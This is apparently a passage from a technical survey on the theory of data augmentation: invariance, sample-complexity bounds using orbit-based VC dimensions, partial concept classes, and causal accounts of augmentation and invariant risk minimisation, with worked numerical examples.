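Averaging a model's outputs over transformed copies of the input makes the model exactly invariant. Training with augmentation does not guarantee this, and in one study the trained networks gave inconsistent answers on rotations of unfamiliar kinds of image. If the loss is convex in the output, the loss of the average output is at most the average of the losses. Suppose a model assigns the correct label "cow" a probability of 0.9 when the photograph is upright and 0.5 when it is upside down. With squared loss, the average loss is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13, while the averaged output of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09. If the transformations also leave the joint distribution of inputs and labels unchanged, the same inequality holds for the risk, so averaging the outputs of any trained model cannot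 increase its risk.

The number of mistakes is not a convex loss, and averaging can increase it. If the correct label receives probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0 in the four orientations, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 is right in three of them. The average is 0.45, so the averaged classifier is wrong in all four. Lyle and colleagues construct a similar counterexample. In their experiments with images of clothing, averaging at test time consistently lowered the convex training loss but did not improve accuracy to the same extent.

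Averaging outputs can also reduce the KL divergence between Q and P. Many functions have the same orbit average, so averaging merges them, and merging cannot increase the divergence. Lyle and colleagues illustrate the effect of invariance on the divergence with rules that label binary strings. Suppose the strings have length 10, the training data contain 200 different strings, and the learner picks at random among all rules that fit the data. The divergence is then 200 bits. If the learner considers only rules that depend on the number of ones, there are 11 cases to label and the divergence is at most 11 bits.

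For neural networks, nobody has a closed formula for the divergence after averaging. Lyle and colleagues instead compared two networks that classify household objects from lists of points in space, whose order is irrelevant. The network that ignored the order had a divergence of 944, an error bound of 0.53 and a test error of 24.5%. The one without this invariance had a divergence of 24,957 and a test error of 65%. Its bound was 1.75, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The second network also had many more parameters, so invariance may not account for the whole difference.

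### Data with a preferred orientation

Left-right flips of cow photographs come close to exact invariance, but half turns do not. If the test photographs are all upright, the model above has a squared loss of 0.01 without output averaging and 0.09 with it. Chen and colleagues extend their results to approximate invariance, where averaging introduces a bias.

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, observe that theoretical work on augmentation almost always assumes that transformed data are as likely as the originals. To test this, they randomly transform half of a dataset and train a network to identify the transformed examples. If the distribution is invariant, the network cannot beat 50% accuracy on new examples. For handwritten digits under quarter turns, the network reached 86.9%, close to the maximum of 87.5%, which is below 100% because a quarter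 of the random turns leave the digit as it was. Under rotations in three dimensions, it reached 93.9% on ModelNet40, a collection of digital models of everyday objects, and 98.3% on the molecules in the QM9 dataset, so none of these three datasets is close to invariant.

They then trained models with and without random rotations and tested them on the original, unrotated test data. On ModelNet40, augmentation lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 62.0%. It also lowered accuracy on the digits, from 98.8% to 97.6%, perhaps partly because a rotated 6 can look like a 9. But on QM9, augmentation reduced the error in predicting the strength of a molecule's electric dipole from 0.275 to 0.245 debye, and for nearly all the other properties it either helped or did little harm.

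The difference probably arises because orientation helps predict the label much more in ModelNet40 than in QM9, so random rotation discards more useful information there. Lawrence and colleagues predicted a ModelNet40 object's category with 12.5% accuracy from only a crude measure of its orientation, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. The same measure reduced the error in predicting QM9 properties by only about 2 to 5%.

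This explains why augmentation does little harm on QM9, but not why it helps. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that small groups of atoms may lack a preferred orientation even when whole molecules have one. When they repeated their test on such groups, the network's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. The drop fits their explanation, but they have not shown that this lack of a preferred orientation accounts for the improvement.

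Their analysis of linear regression also shows that exact invariance is not always necessary. Suppose the inputs are normal, the true relationship is linear and invariant, and there are more examples than coefficients. If d₀ of the d input dimensions are invariant, the expected excess risk is

without augmentation: σ²d/(n − d − 1)

with full augmentation: σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. With 50 examples, 20 dimensions of which 10 are invariant, and σ² = 1, the risk falls from 0.69 to 0.26, even if the inputs have a preferred orientation. With more coefficients than examples, augmentation can raise the risk instead. This happens when a non-invariant feature is strongly correlated with an invariant one that determines the label. Ordinary regression can use either feature to predict the label, but augmentation makes the non-invariant one useless.

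### Efficiency on one distribution and robustness to another

Lyle and colleagues describe a case where the augmented risk is misleading. The label depends only on the size of a number, not its sign, and nearly all the numbers are positive. If 99% are positive, and a model is always right on positive numbers and always wrong on negative ones, its risk is 1%, but averaging its loss over x and −x gives 50%. This greatly overestimates the risk on the original distribution, but it is the correct risk for a distribution with equally many positive and negative numbers. That second risk might matter more if the data are likely to change.

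Exact invariance excludes such a change. If gX and X have the same distribution, every predictor, even one trained without augmentation, has the same risk on transformed data as on the originals. Swapping backgrounds would satisfy this assumption only if cows already appeared on sand as often as camels did. The colour of the ground would then not help to distinguish the two animals, so a predictor trained by ERM would gain no accuracy from using it.

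The variance results therefore explain how augmentation can reach the same accuracy with fewer examples from one distribution, but not how it makes a model robust to another. Reduced variance cannot explain why swapping backgrounds improved Roder and Schweighofer's results on Waterbirds. Bird and background always matched in their training data, so even with unlimited examples from that distribution, a rule that used only the background would have done as well under ERM as one that used the bird.

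## The learning-theoretic view: invariant labels reduce the number of examples needed

The variance results assume distributional invariance, whereas Shao and colleagues assume only that labels are invariant on the orbits of natural inputs, which are inputs drawn from the data distribution. They study the sample complexity, which is the number of labelled examples a learner needs for its risk on natural photographs to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

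Fyfe (1992), in *Invariance hints and the VC dimension*, described an invariance as a partition of the input space in which all inputs in the same part share a label. Two inputs from the same part form an example of the invariance, and Fyfe hoped such pairs could replace some of the labelled examples. Abu-Mostafa (1993), in *Hints and the VC Dimension*, analysed how an invariance hint changes the VC dimension and estimated how many examples are needed to learn the hint itself.

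### Whether the class contains a suitable hypothesis

The value of augmentation depends on the hypothesis class as well as on the transformations. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with four inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a group that consists of the identity and the sign flip. The orbits are {1, −1} and {2, −2}. The natural data contain only 1 and 2, in equal proportions and both with label 0. By label invariance, −1 and −2 also have the label 0, although they never occur. Three classes with one hypothesis each illustrate the three settings:

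| Setting | The only hypothesis in the class | Correct on 1 and 2 | Correct on −1 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariantly realisable | Answer 0 for every number | Yes | Yes |
| Relaxed realisable | Answer 1 for negative numbers, 0 for positive ones | Yes | No |
| Agnostic | Answer 1 for positive numbers, 0 for negative ones | No | Yes |

In the invariantly realisable setting, some hypothesis in the class makes no mistakes on natural inputs or on anything in their orbits. The relaxed realisable setting requires only that some hypothesis make no mistakes on natural inputs. For example, the hypothesis may correctly classify every photograph that people take, including slightly tilted ones, but misclassify upside-down cars. In the agnostic setting, every hypothesis may make mistakes on natural inputs. The true labels are invariant in all three settings, so the settings differ only in what the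 class can express.

### Counting orbits instead of inputs

The ordinary VC dimension counts inputs that a class can label freely, but some of this freedom is irrelevant if the learner knows the orbits, since two inputs in the same orbit must have the same label. Shao and colleagues therefore define two dimensions that count at most one input per orbit:

- The VC dimension across orbits, VC_ao, is the largest k for which hypotheses in the class can produce every labelling of some k inputs from k different orbits.
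- The VC dimension of orbits, VC_o, is the same except that each labelling must come from a hypothesis that is constant on each of the k orbits.

The second definition is stricter, so VC_o ≤ VC_ao ≤ VC, where VC is the ordinary dimension.

Suppose we have k upright photographs and n evenly spaced rotations, which produce nk images in k orbits. If a large neural network can label these images in every possible way, its ordinary VC dimension on them is nk. At most k of the images can come from different orbits, and the network can label the k upright ones in every possible way, so VC_ao is k. The network can also give all the images in an orbit the same label and choose that label independently for each orbit, so VC_o is also k. With 10 photographs and 36 rotations, the ordinary VC dimension is 360, while VC_ao and VC_o are both 10.

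The two orbit dimensions differ if the class consists of all hypotheses that label each upright photograph differently from its upside-down copy. This constraint removes one free choice per orbit, so the ordinary dimension is (n − 1)k, or 350 in the example. VC_ao is still 10, because the upright photographs can have any labels. VC_o is 0, because no hypothesis is constant on any orbit.

How much these differences matter depends on the data. Suppose all 360 images are equally common, and a learner is wrong on half of the images whose labels it cannot determine. To reach a risk of 5%, it must determine the labels of 90% of the images. If it does not know the orbits, it must see 90% of the images, which takes about 830 random examples. With augmentation, it needs to see only one image from each of 90% of the orbits, which takes about 22 examples. But if all natural photographs are upright,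 the learner needs only about 22 examples even without augmentation, because the other 350 images never occur.

More generally, if no two natural inputs share an orbit, standard VC theory gives ERM without augmentation a guarantee that depends on VC_ao. Augmentation may still help by excluding hypotheses that fit the original examples but not their transformed copies, though the general guarantee for augmentation does not imply this gain.

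### What pooled augmentation gains

Shao and colleagues analyse pooled augmentation with every transformed copy of every example included. In the invariantly realisable setting, they prove that it needs at most on the order of

(VC_ao + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors in VC_ao/ε. The standard bound for plain ERM has VC in place of VC_ao.

The proof draws twice as many examples as needed and splits them at random into a training half and a test half. Suppose a hypothesis fits all the augmented training data but misclassifies a photograph x in the test half. Then the training half cannot contain any member of x's orbit, since augmentation would have turned it into x with the correct label. An orbit with many examples is very unlikely to fall entirely in the test half, so such orbits rarely account for many mistakes. The other orbits have few examples each, so the class can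 label at most a small multiple of VC_ao of their examples in every possible way. The usual VC argument then bounds the mistakes on these orbits.

Shao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, since a better upper bound for augmentation does not show that plain ERM needs more examples. For any hypothesis class, they construct a group with VC_ao at most 5 for which every learner without information about the group needs at least on the order of VC/ε examples. They take a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way and split it at random into two orbits, one for each label. A learner that knows the orbits needs only one example from each, while any other learner has to guess the label of every input it has not seen. The result shows that knowing the transformations can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but it does not show this for rotations or flips, because they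 designed the group in the proof to match the labels.

### Where pooled augmentation falls short

For some classes, pooled augmentation needs far more examples than the best possible learner. In one such case, the inputs are the integers from 1 to 200 and their negatives, and the transformations are sign flips. Each hypothesis assigns the label 1 to 100 of the positive integers and 0 to everything else. The true rule is one of these hypotheses, chosen at random. The natural data consist of the 100 positive integers that it labels 0, all equally common. The problem is invariantly realisable, because the true rule also assigns 0 to the negatives of these integers.

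Suppose the learner has seen 50 of the natural numbers. Augmentation adds their negatives with the label 0, but every hypothesis already labels all negative numbers 0, so the copies provide no information. The learner must choose a hypothesis that labels 100 of the 150 unseen positive numbers 1, even though 50 of those 150 are natural numbers with the label 0. Whichever 100 it picks, on average about 33 of them are natural numbers, so its risk is about 33%.

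The same problem affects every proper learner, meaning one that must output a member of the hypothesis class. The general construction uses 2d positive numbers. Each hypothesis labels d of them as 1, and VC_ao is d. Shao and colleagues add one very common input that is easy to label, which makes the informative numbers rare and gives a lower bound of order d/ε on the number of examples. For instance, they show that 156 examples are too few when d = 100 and ε = 1%, because for some true rule, a proper learner's risk exceeds 1% with probability greater than one in nine.

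A learner that can output a rule outside the class needs no examples. Suppose the test input is 7. Every hypothesis labels −7 as 0, so a true rule that is constant on the orbit {7, −7} must also label 7 as 0. The same reasoning gives the correct label, 0, for every other test input from the natural data. The rule "always answer 0" is not in the class, because every hypothesis must label 100 numbers as 1. Adding it to the class would not guarantee success for pooled augmentation, which could still select any other hypothesis that fits the training data. VC_o is 0 in this problem because invariance alone determines the answers.

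### Using invariance at the test input

Shao and colleagues apply this reasoning to any hypothesis class by using the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1988. Each vertex is a labelling of the training inputs and the test input that some hypothesis produces, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at exactly one input. When the training labels are compatible with both labellings on an edge, the predictor must choose between the two. It makes this choice for every edge in advance, independently of which input is the test input.

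For example, suppose a class allows at most one camel among three photographs. The graph has four vertices, one for "no camels" and one for each photograph that could show the camel. Three edges connect "no camels" to the other vertices. If the predictor chooses "no camels" on every edge, it is always right when there are no camels. When there is one, it is wrong only if the camel is in the test photograph, which happens with probability 1/3 if the photographs are in random order. If the predictor made the opposite choice on every edge, it would always be wrong when there are no camels.

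Haussler and colleagues proved that the predictor can always make its choices so that, whichever labelling is true, it chooses against that labelling on at most VC edges, where VC is the VC dimension. With m training inputs and one test input in random order, the probability of a mistake is therefore at most VC/(m + 1).

Shao and colleagues modify the graph by keeping only the labellings that come from hypotheses constant on the orbit of every training input and of the test input. The VC dimension of the remaining labellings is at most VC_o, which reduces the expected risk to at most VC_o/(m + 1). Since the learner builds a new graph for each test input, its predictions need not match any single hypothesis in the class. They suggest that this gives some theoretical support to test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to the inputs it receives after training.

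Even when expected risk is bounded, an occasional sample can lead to a very bad predictor. Running the method on about log(1/δ) separate samples and using further examples to select the best result limits the probability of this to δ. This takes on the order of VC_o · log(1/δ)/ε examples. Every learner needs at least on the order of (VC_o + log(1/δ))/ε, so the result is optimal except for how it depends on δ.

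### How correctly labelled copies can do harm

In the relaxed realisable setting, pooled augmentation can be worse than plain ERM even though every copy is labelled correctly. In an example from Shao and colleagues, there are 1,000 birds, each in one natural photograph, with land birds always on land and water birds always on water. The transformation swaps the background, which does not change the kind of bird. The hypothesis class contains only two rules, and both use only the background. The matching rule predicts "water bird" on water and "land bird" on land, and the reversed rule does the opposite.

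Plain ERM needs only one example, because a land bird on land rules out the reversed rule and leaves the matching rule, which is correct on all natural photographs. Augmentation adds a copy of the same bird on water, still labeled "land bird". The matching rule now gets only the original right and the reversed rule gets only the copy right, so both have an empirical risk of 50%, however many photographs the learner collects. The learner must then choose arbitrarily between the matching rule, whose risk is 0, and the reversed rule, whose risk is 100%.

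Augmentation hurts here because neither hypothesis is constant on an orbit, so neither can fit both a photograph and its copy. The hypothesis class can use only the background, and augmentation removes the background's correlation with the label.

A more sophisticated algorithm could memorise the label of each bird in the pooled data, but this would not help it label new birds. For that, it would need information about which kind of bird appears on which background, which the pooled data don't provide because they show every bird on both. If the algorithm mislabels half of the unseen birds, its training data must include 90% of all birds for it to reach a risk of 5%. That takes about 2,300 random examples, while plain ERM needs one.

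For the general case, Shao and colleagues define a quantity μ that determines how many examples the best algorithm needs if it receives the pooled data without being told which inputs are originals. If μ is greater than the ordinary VC dimension, pooled augmentation does worse than plain ERM on some distribution. In the bird example, the VC dimension is 1 and μ is at least 500. Since μ is hard to calculate, they also give a simpler dimension that is at most 2μ. It is not known whether μ can exceed that dimension.

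The bird example is compatible with the large gains that Roder and Schweighofer obtained by swapping backgrounds in Waterbirds. Their neural networks could learn to recognise the birds themselves, and their test included birds on mismatched backgrounds. Shao and colleagues measure risk only on natural photographs, where the backgrounds always match. (The later analysis by Montasser and colleagues covers transformed distributions as well, and depends on the VC dimension of the combined functions h(T(x)).)

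The danger is smaller for large networks than for the two-hypothesis class, because large networks can usually express some rule that fits both the originals and the copies. It is more realistic for small models, or for images so coarse that the background is visible but the bird is not. Even so, augmentation with valid labels can lower a neural network's accuracy, as random rotation did in Lawrence and colleagues' ModelNet40 experiment. That experiment does not establish whether the network could not express a good invariant rule or merely failed to learn one from the available data.

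### Keeping the originals separate

The pooled data do not show which members of each orbit occur in the original data. Shao and colleagues use this information in an algorithm called ERM-INV, which selects a hypothesis by ERM on the original data alone. If a test input belongs to the orbit of a training example, the algorithm gives it that example's label. Otherwise it uses the selected hypothesis.

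In the bird example, ERM-INV needs only one photograph to select the matching rule, which correctly classifies every new bird in a natural photograph. For a bird in the training data, the algorithm gives the recorded label on either background. It would still misclassify a new land bird on water. Separating the originals therefore restores low risk on natural photographs but does not make the predictor robust to a change in backgrounds.

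In the relaxed realisable setting, ERM-INV needs on the order of (VC_ao + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. In the agnostic setting, ERM-INV comes within ε of the lowest risk in the class with on the order of (VC_ao + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, again up to logarithmic factors.

ERM-INV does no better than plain ERM on the 200 positive numbers, because each orbit contains at most one natural input. The modified one-inclusion predictor solves that problem without any examples, but it has no guarantee for the birds, where the class contains no invariant hypothesis. Developers seldom know which case they are in, so Shao and colleagues describe a third algorithm that adapts to the degree of invariance. They measure this degree by η, the share of natural inputs whose orbits receive more than one label from the best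 error-free hypothesis. This share is 0 for the numbers and 100% for the birds. The algorithm tries a range of values for η, restricts the allowed labellings accordingly, and selects the predictor with the lowest error on held-out examples. Shao and colleagues leave open whether this method is optimal.

### Transformations that do not form a group

The guarantees for pooled augmentation and ERM-INV require the transformations to form a group. The proof for pooled augmentation relies on augmenting a training photograph to produce every x in its orbit. This fails for cropping, which has no inverse. The one-inclusion predictors and the lower bounds do not need a group, as long as the transformations include the identity. Shao and colleagues consider it an open question what form of guarantee is right for pooled augmentation under arbitrary transformations.

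Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) obtain a similar saving for any perturbation map U in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*. They treat a hypothesis as undefined at x if its output varies over U(x), and they count an undefined output as a mistake. This turns the class into a partial class, whose VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class produces every labelling without undefined outputs. When U(x) is the orbit of x, this dimension equals VC_o.

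If some hypothesis is correct on all of U(x) for every natural x, the number of labelled examples needed for low ordinary risk depends on the partial class's dimension, even when the ordinary VC dimension is infinite. For example, suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and a linear classifier must have a margin of γ, meaning that it gives the same answer everywhere within a distance γ of each natural input. The partial class then has a dimension of about 1/γ², while the ordinary VC dimension is one more than the number of coordinates. For images with a million pixel values and γ = 0.1, these dimensions are about 100 and 1,000,001.

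Achieving low risk on the altered inputs too requires more data, but the extra data can be unlabelled. Attias and colleagues first learn a predictor from the labelled examples and use it to label a larger set of unlabelled inputs. They then train a second predictor to be correct on every altered version of those inputs. The number of labelled examples needed still depends on the dimension of the partial class.

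### Results for partial classes

Partial classes explain why a good learner may have to go outside the hypothesis class, since ERM can fail on them even when their VC dimension is finite. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) describes a partial class that is easy to learn but that no ordinary class of bounded VC dimension can represent. It also proves that, for any fixed number of labels, a partial class is learnable if and only if its Natarajan dimension, which generalises the VC dimension to more than two labels, is finite.

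Later work on partial classes also resolves the dependence on δ that Shao and colleagues left open. The one-inclusion predictor has a low expected risk, but it can perform badly too often to give the best high-probability guarantee. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, solve this by combining one-inclusion predictors trained on successively longer portions of the sample. For a partial class of VC dimension d and m examples, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the risk is at most

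9.64 · (d + log(2/δ))/m

In the invariantly realisable setting, d is VC_o, and the bound matches the lower bound of Shao and colleagues up to a constant factor. For a risk of 5% with 95% confidence, the upper bound requires about 2,640 examples when d is 10 and about 8,420 when d is 40. If four rotations reduce the relevant dimension from 40 to 10, the upper bound requires about a third as many examples rather than a quarter, because the term for δ does not shrink.

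*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) settles the case where no partial hypothesis fits the data. On the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the lowest risk in the partial class. For invariance, that lowest risk can be very high, because a hypothesis counts as wrong on every natural input whose orbit it does not label uniformly. Both hypotheses in the bird example vary on every orbit, so they count as wrong everywhere and the theorem guarantees nothing. It therefore does not replace ERM-INV, whose guarantee is relative to the ordinary risk of the best hypothesis.

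These optimal learners are hard to use in practice. A one-inclusion graph requires the learner to determine which labellings the class can produce, and the number of labellings can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) reduces this burden by showing how to learn a partial class using a subroutine that reports only whether some hypothesis fits a given set of labelled inputs. For neural networks, even this check can be computationally hard.

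Pooled augmentation is easier to implement, but including every copy takes a lot of computation when the group is large. *Data Augmentation* (2026) proves, in a framework based on Fourier analysis, that augmenting with a random subset of the group can achieve the same optimal sample complexity as using the whole group. The required size of the subset depends on the dimension of the invariant part of the problem, not the size of the group. However, a subset does not generally make the model exactly invariant. If the hypothesis space is rich enough, exact invariance requires averaging over the entire group.

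## The causal view: augmentation as an intervention on what does not determine the label

Most of the guarantees so far concern the training distribution. Explaining robustness to other distributions requires stating how they may differ from it. Causal theories assume that any part of the data-generating process can change except the mechanism that connects the causal feature with the label. In this view, augmentation works by imitating such changes.

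### Inferring the invariance from several domains

The causal approach began without augmentation. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use data from several domains, such as different experimental conditions. If no intervention acts on the label, the distribution of the label given all its direct causes is the same in every domain. They therefore test each subset of the measured variables for this property and keep the variables that belong to every subset that passes. If the domains are all alike, the test gives little information about which variables are causes. For normally distributed data, for instance, every subset can pass.

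Single pixels are not plausible causes of a label, so Arjovsky and colleagues search for a representation Φ instead, a function that turns an image into features. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), chooses Φ and a classifier w to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in each training domain e separately

Here Rᵉ is the risk in domain e. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the best way to use grass as evidence differs between them, so Φ has to discard grass. The constrained problem is hard to solve, so the practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty.

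Two proofs show how IRM can fail. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, study a problem with two binary features, shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label in 90% of examples in every domain. Colour agrees with it in 80% and 75% of examples in the two training domains, but in only 10% in the test domain. A predictor that used only shape would have a test loss (half the mean squared error) of 0.18. Even with unlimited data, ERM has a test loss of 0.28, and the simplified form of IRM behind the practical version has a test loss of 0.38. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that IRM can fail badly when the test data differ enough from the training data. They also show that, even in a linear model, IRM relies on spurious features unless there are more training domains than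 spurious dimensions. Photographs would typically have far more spurious dimensions than a dataset has domains.

With augmentation, the developer states in advance that, for example, the ground does not determine the animal, so this does not have to be inferred from the data.

### Editing the photograph instead of moving the cow

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, state when augmentation amounts to an intervention. In their model, a hidden confounder such as the country influences both the domain (the landscape) and the label (the animal). The domain produces some features of the photograph, h_d, such as the colour of the ground. The animal produces others, h_y, such as its outline. The photograph is a function of both:

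x = f(h_d, h_y)

Because Switzerland has many cows and many meadows, h_d predicts the label. Someone could break that correlation by leading cows into a desert and photographing them there. Augmentation can replace the trip if editing the finished photograph has the same result as changing the landscape before taking it:

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

Here do(h_d) denotes an intervention that gives h_d a new value and leaves h_y unchanged. Ilse and colleagues call this condition intervention-augmentation equivariance. The new value can be random, so the developer does not need to measure the old one.

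Suppose, for example, that an image has two pixels, and that each is the sum of a background value and the brightness s of the animal:

x = (b₁ + s, b₂ + s)

Swapping the pixels gives (b₂ + s, b₁ + s), the image the same animal would have produced if b₁ and b₂ had changed places, so the condition holds. Suppose instead that the animal is twice as bright in the second pixel, so that x = (b₁ + s, b₂ + 2s). Swapping gives (b₂ + 2s, b₁ + s). Changing only the background would produce this image only if the new background were (b₂ + s, b₁ − s), which depends on the animal. The swap is therefore not an intervention on the background alone, and the condition fails.

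Augmentation can help even if it only partly meets the condition. Ilse and colleagues simulated data with five features in h_d and five in h_y, and added strong random noise to some of them during training. They tested linear regression on data in which h_d no longer predicted the label. With noise added to all five features in h_d, the regression matched the error of one that used h_y alone. With noise added to at least three of them, it still had a lower error than plain ERM, even when noise also disturbed some features in h_y.

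### Choosing transformations with a domain classifier

To select transformations, Ilse and colleagues start with a list of ten, including rotation, flips and changes of brightness or hue. For each one, they train a network to identify which domain a transformed image comes from. They keep the transformation that gives the lowest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, along with any others whose accuracy is within its standard error. They reason that a transformation that hides the domain has erased h_d.

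They tested the method on three datasets. The first has four domains of handwritten digits, rotated by 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. The second is Colored MNIST, a benchmark by Arjovsky and colleagues. Digits up to 4 have one label and higher digits the other, but a random quarter of the images have the wrong one. The colour matches the resulting label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The third dataset, PACS, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table shows accuracy on domains the networks had not seen in training.

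| Dataset | Plain ERM | Selected transformations | All ten transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7% | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 17.1% | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |

The method selected rotation for the rotated digits, hue and small shifts for Colored MNIST, and four kinds of colour change for PACS. A predictor that uses only shape can reach 75% on Colored MNIST, so 74.1% is close to the best possible result. Random rotation makes 6s and 9s hard to tell apart. They make up about a fifth of the images, so a network that guessed between them would lose about 10 points.

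Colored MNIST also exposes a weakness of the selection method. Colour agrees with shape in 65% of images in one training domain and 70% in the other, so even the best possible domain classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time. The classifiers scored between 50.0% and 50.4% for all ten transformations, and hue ranked ahead of rotation by less than 0.002 percentage points. These accuracies provide almost no evidence for changing the hue, although it was a sensible choice.

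Training with all ten transformations did worse than plain ERM on two of the datasets. Ilse and colleagues suggest that some combinations destroy h_y. They also report that random rotation alone sharply lowers accuracy on PACS, even though rotating a picture of a horse doesn't change its label. Horses usually stand upright, so a network can use orientation as evidence that an image shows a horse. On this reading, orientation belongs to h_y, so a transformation can preserve every label and still violate their condition.

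### What a single domain can teach

Wang and colleagues derive guarantees from a similar idea. They assume that the label arises as

Y = m(g(X), η), with η independent of g(X)

where g(X) is the causal feature, η is random noise and m is an unknown function. The functions g and m and the distribution of η are the same in every domain, but the distribution of inputs may vary freely. A spurious feature may also be correlated with the noise. In Colored MNIST, g(X) indicates whether the digit is above 4, and η determines whether the image carries the wrong label. Colour is correlated with η because it tends to follow the label, including the wrong ones.

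Causal invariant transformations are the maps that leave g unchanged. A causal essential set is a collection of these maps that can turn any input into any other with the same value of g, in one or more steps. Wang and colleagues give the example of triangles with one corner at the origin, where g is the area. Rotations, reflections, a shear that keeps the base and height, and a stretch of one side that shrinks another by the same factor are enough to turn any of these triangles into any other of equal area.

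Let h_s be a predictor that maps each value of g to the answer with the lowest expected loss in the training domain. Wang and colleagues prove three theorems about h_s.

By the first theorem, h_s minimises the worst-case risk over all domains that fit the model. For any such domain P, there is a domain Q with the same inputs but with noise drawn independently of the whole input. In Q, the input provides no information about the label beyond g(X), so no predictor has lower risk than h_s. The risk of h_s is the same in Q as in P, because it depends only on g(X) and η, which are independent in both. Any other predictor therefore has at least as high a risk in Q as h_s has in P, so its worst case is at least as bad as that of h_s. If P is the training domain of Colored MNIST where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, predicting from colour gives an error of 10% in P but 40% in Q, while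 predicting from shape gives 25% in both.

This theorem helps only if g is known. The second theorem replaces g with the set of all causal invariant transformations, and states that h_s also minimises

max over T of E[ℓ(h(T(X)), Y)]

where the expectation is over the training domain. No transformation in the set changes the answers of h_s, since they depend only on g. For a rival, consider the transformation that replaces each input with one standard input that has the same causal feature. The rival's answers then also depend only on g, so its loss is at least that of h_s. Some rivals may still tie with h_s. For example, if two answers are equally good for some value of g and the background is uninformative in the training domain, a model can let the background choose between them.

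The third theorem rules out such ties and requires only a causal essential set. It considers the predictors that satisfy h(T(x)) = h(x) for every T in the set. Among these, the ones with the lowest risk in the training domain are exactly the predictors h_s. A predictor that gives the same answer after each single step also gives the same answer at the end of any sequence of steps. It must therefore treat all inputs with the same causal feature alike, which makes it a function of g, and minimising the risk selects the best such function. (The training method that Wang and colleagues propose, RICE, approximates this constraint with a consistency penalty.)

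All three theorems need only one training domain, because the transformations supply the variation that IRM must get from the data. Even a set of digits in which colour always matched the label would suffice, provided the developer knows that recolouring does not change the label. But the training domain must contain every relevant value of the causal feature, because the transformations leave that feature unchanged. For example, changing the background in a picture of an adult cow does not produce a picture of a calf.

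The guarantee concerns the worst domain, so another predictor may do better in a particular one. If a model will always face data like the second training domain of Colored MNIST, predicting from colour gives an error of 10%, compared with 25% from shape. The causal predictor is the better choice only if the correlation between colour and label may weaken or reverse. Wang and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulation with triangles, where ERM had the lowest error when the test correlation resembled the training one and the highest when it was reversed.

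Worst-case optimality is also a weak property. Suppose some blurred shapes are equally likely to be a cow or a camel. In a domain of only these images, the lowest possible squared loss is 0.25, so no predictor can have a worst-case risk below 0.25. A predictor that matches h_s on the blurred shapes but gives the right animal a probability of 60% in every clear photograph has a loss of 0.16 on the clear photographs, so it ties with h_s in the worst case. The better reason to prefer h_s is that it has the lowest risk in every domain where the noise is independent of the input, as the proof of the first theorem shows.

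### When pooled augmentation is enough

The third theorem imposes invariance as a constraint, but developers usually add the transformed copies to the training set instead. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) examines when adding the copies is enough. Its example is a network that screens for diabetic eye disease using photographs of the retina taken at 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affect the photographs but do not cause the disease.

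They write Z for the factors that influence the input and are correlated with the label without causing it. Let X(z) be the photograph that would have resulted if Z had taken the value z. A predictor h is counterfactually invariant if

h(X(z)) = h(X(z′)) for all z and z′

For example, the network must give a patient the same diagnosis whether the nurse takes the photograph in a dark room or a bright one.

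Wang and Veitch call a transformation label-preserving if it always turns X(z) into X(z′) for some z′, which resembles the condition of Ilse and colleagues. They also assume that the transformations cover every possible value of Z. They then prove that two procedures recover the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest risk on the original data:

- minimising the risk on the original data under a hard consistency constraint, which forces the model to treat x and T(x) identically;
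- minimising the risk on the augmented data, if Z is purely spurious.

The constraint works because the predictors that satisfy it are exactly the counterfactually invariant ones. Pooled augmentation works because random transformations make Z independent of the label, so Z by itself is no longer evidence about the label. But the input might contain evidence that depends on both Z and the label. The "purely spurious" condition rules this out by requiring the label to be independent of X, given Z and the part of X that Z does not affect. The best prediction for an augmented image then depends only on the unaffected part.

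Animal tracks show what happens when this condition fails. Suppose ideal augmentation is like photographing each animal again on both grass and sand, and animals leave tracks only on sand. A model can identify 90% of the animals of each species from their outlines and all of them from their tracks. With half of the images on each surface, a model trained on the pooled images has an error of 0% on sand and 10% on grass, or 5% overall. It is not counterfactually invariant, because moving an animal from sand to grass can change the model's prediction. The hard constraint prevents the model from using the tracks, so its error is 10% on both surfaces.

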